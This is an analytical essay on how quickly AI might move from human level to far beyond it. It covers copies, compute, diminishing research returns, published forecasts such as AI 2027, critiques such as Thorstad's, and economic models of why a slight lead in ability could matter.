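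In the same experiments, teams of ten copies of a fairly small model overtook a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal cost. This suggests that running more copies can make up for using a weaker model, although the small model's cost was measured by what it takes to run its chips and GPT-5.6 Sol's by the price OpenAI charges.

The time saved by adding agents also depends on how evenly the work divides. As *SquidAgent* (2026) points out, a group has to wait for its slowest member. If a job has three parts that take 10 minutes and one that takes an hour, a single agent needs 90 minutes and four agents need 60. *AIRA_2* (2026) measured the trade-off between the number of agents and time in AI research, with one, two, four and eight agents working for up to 72 hours. Its fitted formula has diminishing returns to both. The formula assumes that performance would be perfect with unlimited agents or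 time, so it is no evidence that enough copies could do any task.

### Larger models and shared experience

Training a larger model is the most plausible way for hardware to improve the quality of thought. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute in training as GPT-2, released about four years earlier. In that time the best models went from barely coherent to knowing more general facts than any living person. But some of the increase in effective compute came from better algorithms, and under the strict reading hardware would have to supply all of it.

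Genewein and colleagues note that performance often improves with computing power along an approximate power law, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by the same proportion. If that cut were 10%, a thousandfold increase would reduce the error by 27%. A modest fall in the error at predicting text can greatly improve what a model can do, but nobody has a reliable formula for how much. Redwood Research guesses that each tenfold increase adds a little over one standard deviation of professional skill. If that standard deviation equalled the one for quality across repeated attempts at a task, then beyond the first ten or so attempts, extra computing power would be better used on larger models than on more attempts.

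Developers normally enlarge a model and its training data together, so using 100 times as much computation requires roughly ten times as much text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. Developers could make up some of the shortage with simulations and problems whose answers can be checked, but mostly in fields that already have a way to check them. A larger model also takes more computation to run. If it needs ten times as much per token, the same chips can run only a tenth as many copies.

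AI systems can share experience in a way that human groups can't. A developer can copy a system together with everything it has learned, or combine what many copies learned separately into a single update for all of them. If a new skill takes 1,000 hours of practice, 1,000 copies might collect that practice in an hour. The gains shrink once the copies' experiences start to repeat each other, and sharing can't speed up practice in which each lesson builds on the last. Genewein and colleagues add that watching another agent's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make them. Sharing all experience also conflicts with the method of many attempts, because the copies become more alike and make the same mistakes more often.

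### Millions of systems working together

Genewein and colleagues ask what would happen if developers ran millions or billions of human-level systems, each many times faster than a person. They find it hard to deny that this would be the step to superintelligence, even if no single system were above human level. They think the central question is whether economies can keep supplying enough chips and energy.

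The amount of labour would certainly be large enough. If the expert group that a superintelligence has to beat consisted of 50,000 people working for ten years, it would put in 500,000 years of work. A million copies running at 100 times human speed would put in 100 million years of work in a single year, or 200 times as much. But how much a median person's work is worth relative to an expert's depends on the task. Two hundred years of ordinary work may well be better than one year of expert work on tasks such as reading documents or testing software, but it may be worth nothing on a problem that the median person could never solve.

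Some problems also can't be divided among many copies of an AI. If a problem needs ten years of thought in which every step depends on the last, a million copies are no faster than one, although running at 100 times human speed would reduce the ten years to about five weeks. Neither speed nor extra copies help an exhaustive search much when the number of possible solutions doubles with each added item, because a thousandfold increase in computing power lets it handle only about ten more items. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* used scheduling problems of this kind to argue that much faster AI need not be much better at running an economy, but conceded that general-purpose programs for such problems had recently had great practical success. People don't solve these problems perfectly either, so a system with better shortcuts could still be far ahead of them. Finding better shortcuts takes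 insight, though, and it is uncertain how much insight ordinary minds would produce by working longer.

Human science offers a rough comparison. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists rose by about as much, which would mean that the extra scientists produced no extra advances. But such lists are a poor measure, because people remember only so many great discoveries per generation, however many there are. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, attributed the decline to rising difficulty. The first graphene experiments were simple and led to a Nobel Prize, but within a few years a publishable result required stacking several flawless layers. Under either explanation, major discoveries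 seem to increase much less than proportionally with the number of researchers.

AI groups could waste less of their effort than human ones. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, so a large organisation would need fewer layers of management. They are less sure about specialisation, which gives human groups much of their strength. Today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, and it is an open question whether copies of one model can complement each other as different people do.

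### Unused hardware and unread text

Another reason Bostrom expects a quick gain from computing power is that a lot of it might be unused. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom, calls this a "computing overhang". If the algorithms for human-level AI are very hard to find and chips keep getting cheaper in the meantime, there will be a huge amount of cheap hardware to run the algorithms on once someone finds them. Copies of the AI could soon outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times as fast. Faster progress in hardware before then would therefore make the transition beyond human level quicker, as *Superintelligence 27* says. Bostrom also expects an overhang of content, because a system that reads quickly could absorb the whole internet and become much more capable.

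In the 2014 LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, a participant asked why a human-level system that reads very fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet. Developers would surely have given it the text while it was less intelligent, and would have bought more hardware earlier if it was cheap and helpful. On this view, AI reaches human level partly by using up every such resource, so little is left to exploit afterwards. Another participant added that any overhang of unused resources would give only a one-time gain.

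Others in the discussion tried to defend the overhang argument. One suggested that systems below human level may be unable to read with understanding at all, which would make the text useless to them until they reach that level, but admitted that the sudden arrival of this ability would then need explaining. Another estimated that a new system could gain a factor of 1,000 from buying or renting more hardware and another 1,000 from engineers making inefficient code faster, for a combined factor of a million. When asked why developers would not have done most of this before reaching human level, he replied that they usually get a program working first and make it fast later. That fairly describes a small project, but not companies that already pay to run their models for millions of customers.

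Language models read much of the internet long before they could do most human jobs, which mostly supports the sceptic's view on content. The evidence on hardware is more mixed, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one. A developer that spent 100 days training a model on 10 trillion tokens could then use the same chips to produce about 3.5 million tokens a second, enough for some 350,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. The actual number would be lower, because chips run less efficiently when producing text than when training. Even so, a developer could run many copies of the first human-level system almost from its first day.

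Developers could already run about as many copies of the previous model, so the size of that population would not change suddenly, but how much the copies achieve could. As long as AI lacks some necessary skill, people have to supply it. If every ten hours of AI work needs an hour of human attention, 350,000 copies working around the clock need 35,000 people on duty at any moment, and further copies have to wait. Once the AI has that skill, extra copies no longer need extra people. This is the best answer to the sceptic, because hardware that was already in full use before human level can still produce much more afterwards.

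### Uneven abilities

Because AI improves unevenly, its other skills will already be above human level when its weakest skill reaches it. A participant in the same discussion made this point about machines that have far more speed and memory than people but think less well.

The calculation for many attempts also gives a rough estimate of how far a system's average skill will be above the human median when its weakest skill reaches that median. Suppose the system has 100 independent skills, normally distributed around its average. The weakest is then about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, just as the best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 above. If all the skills improve together, the average will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the human median at that point. With ten skills, the figure is about 1.5. The standard deviation here is the spread between the machine's own skills,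 which is very wide by human standards for current systems, so many of their skills would by then be far beyond the best person's.

Human-level AI has to match the median person at most tasks, not all of them. A system at this level on 90 of the 100 skills would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the human median but still be below it on the other ten. Independence between skills is also too strong an assumption, because better training tends to improve several skills together. If the skills rise and fall as a group, the weakest is closer to the average.

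The first system to match people at everything would be superhuman at many tasks without any further research. That alone would not bring it close to superintelligence, because its weakest skills would still be at the level of an ordinary person. More computing power helps least if those are skills where no program can pick out the best attempt, such as judging which research question is worth years of work.

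## How much research the step beyond human level would take

Running more copies of a human-level system would help least with its weakest skills, so taking AI far beyond people would probably require new ideas as well. How long a fixed number of researchers would take to find them depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Economists have a simple model of this, and several groups have applied it to AI software.

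### Research with diminishing returns

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work developers can get from a given amount of hardware. Let C be cumulative research, which is all the effort that people have ever put into improving that software. The model is

A ∝ C^r

Each time cumulative research doubles, A doubles r times. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes the software four times as efficient, while if r is ½, researchers have to quadruple it to double A. Returns diminish at any value of r, because each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. That factor is 4 when r is ½, 2 when r is 1, and about 1.19 when r is 4. If one unit of ability means one doubling of A, then r describes how steeply Bostrom's recalcitrance rises.

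Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two reasons for this form. People make the easiest discoveries first, and each discovery tends to improve software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Costs in industries such as aerospace and shipbuilding have also fallen by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubled. But factories improve through production experience as well as research, so this evidence is indirect, as Forethought acknowledges.

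Suppose research effort has been growing at a continuous rate g and stands at E today. Past effort then adds up to E/g, or 1/g years of work at today's level. If g is 0.5, which means growth of about 65% a year, everything researchers have found so far took the equivalent of only two years of work at that level.

If effort then stays at E, cumulative research after t years is E/g + Et, which is (1 + gt) times what it was. A therefore gains

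r × log₂(1 + gt)

doublings. With g = 0.5, that is r doublings after 2 years, 2r after 6, 3r after 14 and 4r after 30. If effort had kept growing, cumulative research would have multiplied by e^(gt), and A would have gained about 10r doublings in 14 years.

When research effort stops growing, progress continues at its old pace at first. If g is 0.5, it slows to half that pace after two years and to an eighth after 14. A short gap could close before the slowdown mattered much, while a long one might take lifetimes. The slowdown is milder in a field that had been growing slowly. With g = 0.1, 14 years of fixed effort would achieve about 63% as many doublings as continued growth would, compared with 30% when g is 0.5.

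### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. According to Forethought, Epoch's central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimization method), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

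None of these figures is directly about human-level AI with fixed hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought starts from the figure for image recognition and adjusts it in five steps.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems abler | 2.8 |
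| Developers also improve systems after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger scales of hardware to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are little more than guesses. Forethought doubled the figure to account for greater ability, based on small machine-learning experiments that suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested 2.5. It then lowered the figure from 3 to 1.7 based on the difference between two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Forethought's final range is 0.4 to 3.6.

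The starting estimate has problems too. Epoch measured research by the number of researchers, but the average researcher may have become better or worse over the period. Computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments.

The figure of 1.2 also shouldn't be used in the formula for fixed effort, because it measures what extra researchers add when computing power stays the same. Forethought assumes that doubling their number speeds up progress by only 23%, because they duplicate some of one another's work and share the same computers. A fixed team that works for another year adds a year of computing time as well as a year of labour, with no increase in duplication or competition for computers. In Forethought's equations, at its median settings, each doubling of software would take such a team about 19% longer than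 the last. The formula for fixed effort gives the same result when r is 4, whereas an r of 1.2 would make each doubling take 78% longer.

The choice makes a very large difference. The table shows how many times more efficient software would become under fixed effort, again with g = 0.5.

| r | After 2 years | After 6 years | After 14 years | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63 million years |
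| 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 12 | 630 years |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 9 years |

A figure of 63 million years means, in effect, that researchers would never get there without more people, more computing power or a different kind of AI. But all three values of r are within or close to the range that informed people consider possible, so the model alone isn't enough to determine whether the claim is true.

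### Human-only years from coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the gap more directly in a forecast that supplemented *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. They asked how long humans would need to do the research for each step if the number of researchers and their hardware stayed the same.

The steps start from a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task in AI research as well as the leading company's best programmer, but faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard across all AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its best and median researchers. A superintelligence has a similar lead in every cognitive task.

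| Step | Median human-only years | 80% interval | Median calendar years with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 1.5 to 10 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3 to 380 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 0.16 |

They reached the four years by considering several cases. The coder might already be a good researcher, which would make the time zero. It might need only new training tasks, which people could build in about two years. Or it might need much more efficient algorithms or a real scientific advance, and they guessed about five years for each.

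The 19-year estimate comes from their model of diminishing returns. They assumed that AI would match the company's median researcher after a total of 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, and its best researcher after 5 more. Going from 10 years to 15 multiplies cumulative research by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large on their scale, so cumulative research must be multiplied by 1.5 twice, or by 2.25. This raises the total from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years. Superintelligence requires crossing roughly one and a half further gaps of that double size. That would take about 80 more years with these central values, and the median of their simulation, which allows for uncertainty, was 95.

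The results depend heavily on the two starting numbers. If going from the median researcher to the best took 10 years instead of 5, the next step would take 60 years instead of 19. In a field that had been growing at 0.5 a year, AI might match the median researcher after only 2 years' worth of work. If it then took 5 more to match the best, the next step would take 79 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their figure of 10 years a quick estimate.

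Their assumptions imply an r of about 4, higher than most of the estimates above. This figure comes partly from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The respondents' median estimate was that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone in their company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were as good as the median person. If 50% more research can produce a gain of roughly that size, the returns are very good. But the respondents were comparing colleagues, and differences between people are a poor guide to how hard it is to improve machines.

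Even with such good returns, going from the superhuman coder to superintelligence would take more than a century of human-only work by the median estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't expect a small gap, but they don't rule one out, since the low ends of the three intervals add up to only about 6 years.

### Where the fast forecasts get their speed

A toy example from Forethought shows how much the feedback loop can speed up progress. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first 2 papers double the efficiency of AI software. The next doubling takes 3 papers, the one after that 4.5, and so on. If each doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1, and efficiency would in theory become infinite after 8 months. If a single human researcher writes all the papers, ideas get harder to find at the same rate, but the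 doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, so the third doubling is still unfinished after 8 months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast works the same way. They expect the superhuman coder to speed up AI research by a factor of 5, the superhuman researcher by 25, the superintelligent researcher by 250 and superintelligence by 2,000. These speed-ups shrink 95 years of human work to about two months in their forecast. Forethought also expects rapid progress mainly because of the loop. It thinks AI that can do all AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, starting with an immediate, roughly eightfold speed-up.

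AI Futures Project's newer model, published in December 2025, moves the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. The change affects when the starting point arrives, so it isn't a reason to revise the estimate of how many years the research after that point would take humans alone. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes where the later progress in the newer model comes from in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Once AI is better than any person at judging which experiments are worth running, its judgement speeds up further research through the same feedback loop.

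A more recent example allows a rough test of how much depends on it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a scenario in which AI Futures Project has AI going from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing top experts in every field in 18 months. In Gan's version, computing power doubles every six months, and better AI makes research ten times as productive by the end. It is possible to remove these from his equation one at a time:

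- With better AI but no growth in computing power, the period lasts about 32 months.
- With growing computing power but no further help from better AI, it lasts about 30 months.
- With neither, it lasts about 81 months, or nearly seven years.

Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and the equation has no separate term for ideas getting harder to find. During the seven years, people would also have constant help from an AI that can already do all the engineering, so without it they would presumably need longer.

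In the best-known quantitative forecasts of a fast transition, the step beyond human level takes a great deal of research, and AI does most of it. These forecasts therefore don't depend on the claim that little research is needed. Yudkowsky and Bostrom come closer to accepting that claim. Both expect AI to improve itself, but they also see reasons why AI might remain easy to improve near human level.

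### The gap in effective compute

The gap can also be expressed in effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues estimate grows tenfold a year. They say this is at the low end of published figures. One method of comparing models across many tests suggests that algorithms improve sixfold a year rather than threefold, which would raise their estimate of total growth in effective compute from about 11-fold a year to about 22-fold.

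How long the step would take depends on how much effective compute separates human-level AI from AI far beyond it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Forethought cites, guesses that a millionfold increase might allow a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Each would also be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. At the current growth rate of tenfold a year, a millionfold increase would take six years. If it came entirely from better algorithms while effort stayed fixed, it would take about 60 years with r = 4 and g = 0.5, and far longer if r were lower.

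Researchers have no accepted way to check guesses like Greenblatt's. Developers have found regular relationships between computing power and scores on existing tests, but these relationships sometimes fail to hold, and the tests were written for people to pass. Genewein and colleagues think ability might rise in proportion to effective compute, in which case it would grow exponentially. Or each equal gain in ability might take ten times as much effective compute as the last, in which case progress would be steady and slow. Current evidence doesn't settle which is right above human level, where nobody has measured general ability.

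Even estimates of past gains from algorithms depend on the direction of measurement. Most researchers ask how much less computation a 2025 algorithm needs to match a 2015 result. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest also asking how much more computation a 2015 algorithm would need to match a 2025 result. That number could be far larger, since old methods may never reach some new abilities. As an analogy, they say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without catching up with the top programs. This is one reason they use a higher r than other forecasters. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't provide a better measure, because nobody can run a 2015 algorithm at the scale needed to get the second number.

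AI seems to have plenty of room for improvement. Forethought estimates that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood, and assumes that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take about 10²⁸. Matching human learning would then be a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. Forethought expects further large gains beyond that, since people learn from little data for the size of their brains and spend only a small part of their lives studying anything relevant to their work. In total, it estimates that software could improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ before reaching its limits. Much of this is guesswork, but it makes a ceiling just above human level unlikely. These estimates don't show how much research the improvements would take.

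### Good ideas become harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that diminishing returns are a strong reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, and the rest are deeper and more wary. Drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

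His example closest to AI is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

The same figures imply a high r. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about 4 times, so r is about 5, close to the 5 to 7 that Forethought reports for computer hardware. If effort had been growing at the same rate before 1971 and had then stayed flat, the formula gives about 10 doublings by 2014. Chips would have improved about a thousandfold instead of about three millionfold, which would still have transformed computing.

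Research can therefore produce large gains despite diminishing returns. Whether the gains are large enough for this step depends on how steeply returns diminish and how large a gain the step requires. Thorstad partly agrees, writing that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He is arguing against the idea that AI will improve itself until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. If the distance from human-level AI to AI far beyond it is short, his argument doesn't refute the claim that a small further amount of research would be enough. If the distance is closer to Kokotajlo and Lifland's century, his argument counts more strongly against that claim than against an intelligence explosion, because fixed research effort means there is no growing supply of AI researchers to make up for the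 harder problems.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The choice of scale accounts for some of this. Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, are logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points a decade multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by ten every decade. This explanation doesn't apply to weather forecasting, because days of useful warning are not a logarithmic measure.

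It isn't clear whether AI research will be more like chip research or drug research. Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition suggests that AI software has had steeper diminishing returns than chips. Forethought's upward adjustments would bring AI software closer to chips, but those adjustments are among the least certain parts of its calculation.

### What experts expect

The best-known survey on this question dates from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report answers from 170 of the 549 people they approached. They asked respondents to suppose that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is close to human-level AI as defined here. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of that point.

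The median answers were 10% and 75%, but they differed considerably between groups. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave medians of 15% and 90%, while the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers gave medians of 5% and 50%. Many respondents came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, so the overall figures probably give too much weight to people who already took the idea seriously.

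Survey respondents could assume that budgets would keep growing and that AI would help with the research, so someone who thought the gap enormous could still have answered 90% for 30 years. The 2-year answer is more informative. If most respondents gave no more than a 10% chance when they could assume both, they should have given even less with research effort held fixed. But they answered before language models existed in anything like their present form, so their views are now mainly of historical interest.

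The newer survey in the RAND report gives only arrival dates, so it doesn't show how much research the step would take. In a much smaller but more relevant exercise for Kokotajlo and Lifland, three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch estimated how long it would take to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, assuming the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027. Their combined estimate was 11.5 years if only humans did the research, with a range from under 2 years to 27, and 1 year if AI could help. Three people are too few to represent expert opinion, but their estimates imply that AI's help would cut the time by about nine-tenths.

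## Why systems slightly better than people could be worth much more

By most of the estimates above, human researchers working alone would need decades to take AI far beyond human level. But AI may not have to be far beyond people to change a great deal. In some kinds of work, a system slightly better than the best person could be worth many times as much as that person, while in others it would be worth hardly any more. If the first kind is common, the effects of AI could grow suddenly soon after it overtakes people, even if its ability rises slowly. Someone who expects a dramatic change at that point could be right about the effects but wrong that only a little more research would take AI from human level to far beyond it.

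### Contests

A small lead is worth most when the reward goes to whoever comes first. In chess, a lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%. While chess programs were catching up with people, the best one gained 100 points in less than two years.

Repetition makes a small advantage more decisive. If there are no draws, a player with a 64% chance of winning each game wins a nine-game match 81% of the time and a 101-game match 99.8% of the time. Suppose two trading firms compete to spot mispriced shares first, and the firm with the slightly better system wins 64% of the time. After thousands of these races, that firm is almost certain to have won more than its rival, and investors may then move their money to it.

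The effect is weaker when there are many rivals. If each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to 10^(rating/400), a system rated 400 points above each of 100 equally rated rivals is ten times as likely to win as any one of them, but it still wins only about 9% of the time (10/110).

Much of the value also comes at someone else's expense. If an AI lawyer wins more cases, its clients gain a lot but their opponents lose about as much, and if both sides hire the same system, the advantage disappears. So a slightly better system can be very profitable in contests like these without making the world much richer.

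AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a broader version of the argument, which is that people do most of the world's valuable work, so going from not quite competitive with them to slightly better could greatly increase what AI is worth. AI Impacts finds this weak because people differ widely in skill, and how far a machine is ahead of or behind them varies from task to task. AI would then overtake people in many small steps rather than at a single moment. The argument would be stronger if the human range turned out to be very narrow on some ability that matters almost everywhere.

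### Long chains of work

A system that makes fewer mistakes can finish jobs that a more careless one almost never finishes, such as a job with 500 steps in which a mistake in any one ruins the result.

| Steps done correctly | Chance of completing all 500 | Number of steps with an even chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.1% | 1.1% | 77 |
| 99.5% | 8% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 61% | 693 |
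| 99.99% | 95% | 6,931 |

Systems that get 99% and 99.9% of single steps right look nearly the same on a test of those steps, but the second completes a job requiring 500 correct steps in a row about 90 times as often. That may not count as a slight improvement, since the second system makes only a tenth as many mistakes. A clearly slight improvement, making 10% fewer mistakes than the first system, raises the chance of completing the job from 0.7% to 1.1%. That chance is two-thirds higher, but the job still nearly always fails.

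*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), models production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the product. The theory is named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. As a result of this sensitivity to mistakes, wages and output in the model rise steeply with skill, and firms put their most careful workers together. Suppose each product needs two workers, and a firm has two workers who get their task right 90% of the time and two who do so 60% of the time. Pairing workers of equal skill gives 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 good products on average, while mixed pairs give 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08.

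A reliable AI would be worth more in a team of reliable workers than among careless ones. Suppose a product works only if five people each get their stage right. If each does so 90% of the time, the product works 59% of the time. Replacing one of them with a perfect machine raises that only to 66%, while replacing all five raises it to 100%.

People do complete long jobs, because they check their work as they go. If a worker gets 99% of steps right and a reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes, about one mistake per thousand steps remains, and the 500-step job succeeds 61% of the time. The more reliable system then saves little more than the cost of the reviewer. Its advantage is largest when mistakes go unnoticed until the end.

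Mistakes also do less damage in many jobs than in a shuttle launch. In *O-ring and foolproof sectors*, Collins discusses the economist Garett Jones's version of Kremer's model, which explains why skill predicts income differences between countries better than differences within them. In that version, less skilled workers who would ruin delicate products can take "foolproof" jobs in the same country and earn only slightly less. An AI slightly more careful than people would add little in such jobs.

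### Serving a whole market

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen tried to explain why star performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* summarises his two reasons. Lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, since two mediocre concerts aren't as good as one great one. A performer can also serve a huge audience at once, for example through recordings. If two recordings cost the same and one is slightly better, nearly everyone may buy the better one.

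Adler (2005) argues in *Stardom and Talent* that stars are often no more talented than much less successful artists. On this kind of account, people enjoy knowing the same artists as their friends, so an early lead in popularity grows. If AI markets work like that, the first company to attract many users might win, and a slightly better system that arrived later could fail.

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, assume that a chief executive's talent raises a firm's value by a percentage, so the same talent is worth more in a larger firm. They fitted the model to American data and estimated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise the firm's value by only 0.016%, or $16 million for a firm worth $100 billion. Yet the most talented chief executive earned over 500% more than the 250th.

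They inferred talent from pay, so the result depends on boards paying executives what they are worth. If some executives in effect set their own pay, differences in pay are weaker evidence of differences in talent. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat's later test, *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that pay fell by 28% between 2007 and 2009 as firm value fell by 17%, then rose by 22% as firm value rose by 19%. This supports the link between pay and firm size, but it doesn't directly measure how much a better executive adds.

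The best executive can run only one firm, but a developer could put copies of the best system in charge of every firm at once. If firms worth $50 trillion in total each gained only 0.016% in value, the total gain would be $8 billion, a large return on one slightly better system. The developer might not keep much of that gain, because if a rival sells a system that is almost as good, customers will pay extra only for the difference.

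AI Impacts points out that copies of a slightly better AI would also mostly replace copies of its predecessor, so the total improvement would be small. The exception is a job that the predecessor could not fill at all, perhaps because a law or a cautious employer required performance at least as good as a person's. Many such jobs could open to AI at once when a system met that standard.

### Results that need a minimum level of ability

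Gradual technical progress might produce a sudden change in value. AI Impacts gives the example of a boat that can sail slightly further than earlier boats, and so may reach an island that none of them could. The same applies to research, because a cure or a proof benefits nobody until someone is good enough to find it.

The argument is strongest just above the best person's level. People have spent centuries making the discoveries within their reach, so an AI that was worse than every specialist would mostly repeat their work. An AI slightly better than the best specialist could solve problems that nobody had been able to solve before. How much it gained would depend on how many valuable problems were just beyond human ability. If 1,000 such problems were spread evenly between the best person's level and twice that level, a system 1% better than that person could solve only 10 of them.

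Discoveries also depend on luck, time and the work of others, so there is no sharp threshold of ability for making one. A slightly less able researcher would often have made the same discovery a few years later, and in such cases the better system's contribution is to bring it forward by those years. AI Impacts says it knows of few large, sudden jumps in either technical performance or value, and that even if jumps in value were common, there would have to be a separate reason to expect one from AI.

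### When people already make few mistakes

The computer scientist Edward Felten, writing in 2018 on the blog Freedom to Tinker, looked at tasks such as recognising faces, where the measure of success is the share of wrong answers. He assumed that the human error rate stays the same while the machine's falls exponentially. Let a right answer be worth R and a wrong one W, and let people be wrong a fraction h of the time and the machine a fraction e. Switching from people to the machine then gains

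(h − e)(R − W)

per decision. This can never exceed h(R − W), however good the machine becomes.

Suppose people misread 5% of medical scans and each mistake costs $1,000. A perfect machine would save $50 a scan. A machine that made half as many mistakes as people would save $25, and further halvings would add $12.50, $6.25 and so on. Most of the benefit therefore comes soon after the machine overtakes people, and later improvements add little. This supports the idea that a small lead can matter, but it counts against the idea that being far beyond people would matter much more.

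The same halvings help much more with the 500-step job. As the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.125%, the chance of success rises from 0.7% to 8%, 29% and 53%. The number of steps multiplied by the error rate is a good guide to how much improvement is left. It is 0.05 for a single scan, where there is little left to gain, and 5 for the long job at a 1% error rate, where almost all of the value is still to be gained.

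Felten says his model leaves things out. A better solution to one task may help with others, and people may buy more of a service once it improves. The model also assumes that nobody uses the machine until it overtakes people, but a hospital might use a cheaper, slightly worse machine earlier, or have a doctor and a machine check each other's work. Part of the burst would then come before the machine overtook people.

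### Research with slow stages

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research as a collection of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Progress depends on an average in which the smallest outputs count most, so brilliant work on one task can't fully make up for slow work on another. The parameter θ sets how much extra weight the smallest outputs get. At θ = −1 the average is the harmonic mean, which gives a car's average speed when it covers equal distances at different speeds.

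Suppose that θ is −1, that machines receive a third of research spending, and that they become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do. A laboratory with a fixed budget shifts money to its slower tasks, and progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / [1 − (1 − 1/√λ)/3]²

As λ grows without limit, this approaches 2.25. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, with microscopes, particle accelerators and other equipment doing the rest, the limit falls to 1.44. Taking tasks over from people makes much more difference. In Jones's formula, assuming that machines start with half of all tasks, the speed-ups compared with today are:

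| Increase in machines' productivity | If people keep all their tasks | If AI takes over 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 times | 1.03 | 2.2 |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 14 |
| Unlimited | 2.25 | 225 |

If AI took over only 25% of people's tasks, even unlimited productivity would make research no more than 4 times as fast. A slight improvement in machines never speeds up research by a larger percentage than the improvement itself. Making machines 10% more productive speeds up research by about 3% when people keep all their tasks and 9% when AI has taken over most of them. By contrast, a small lead can grow in a contest or a long chain.

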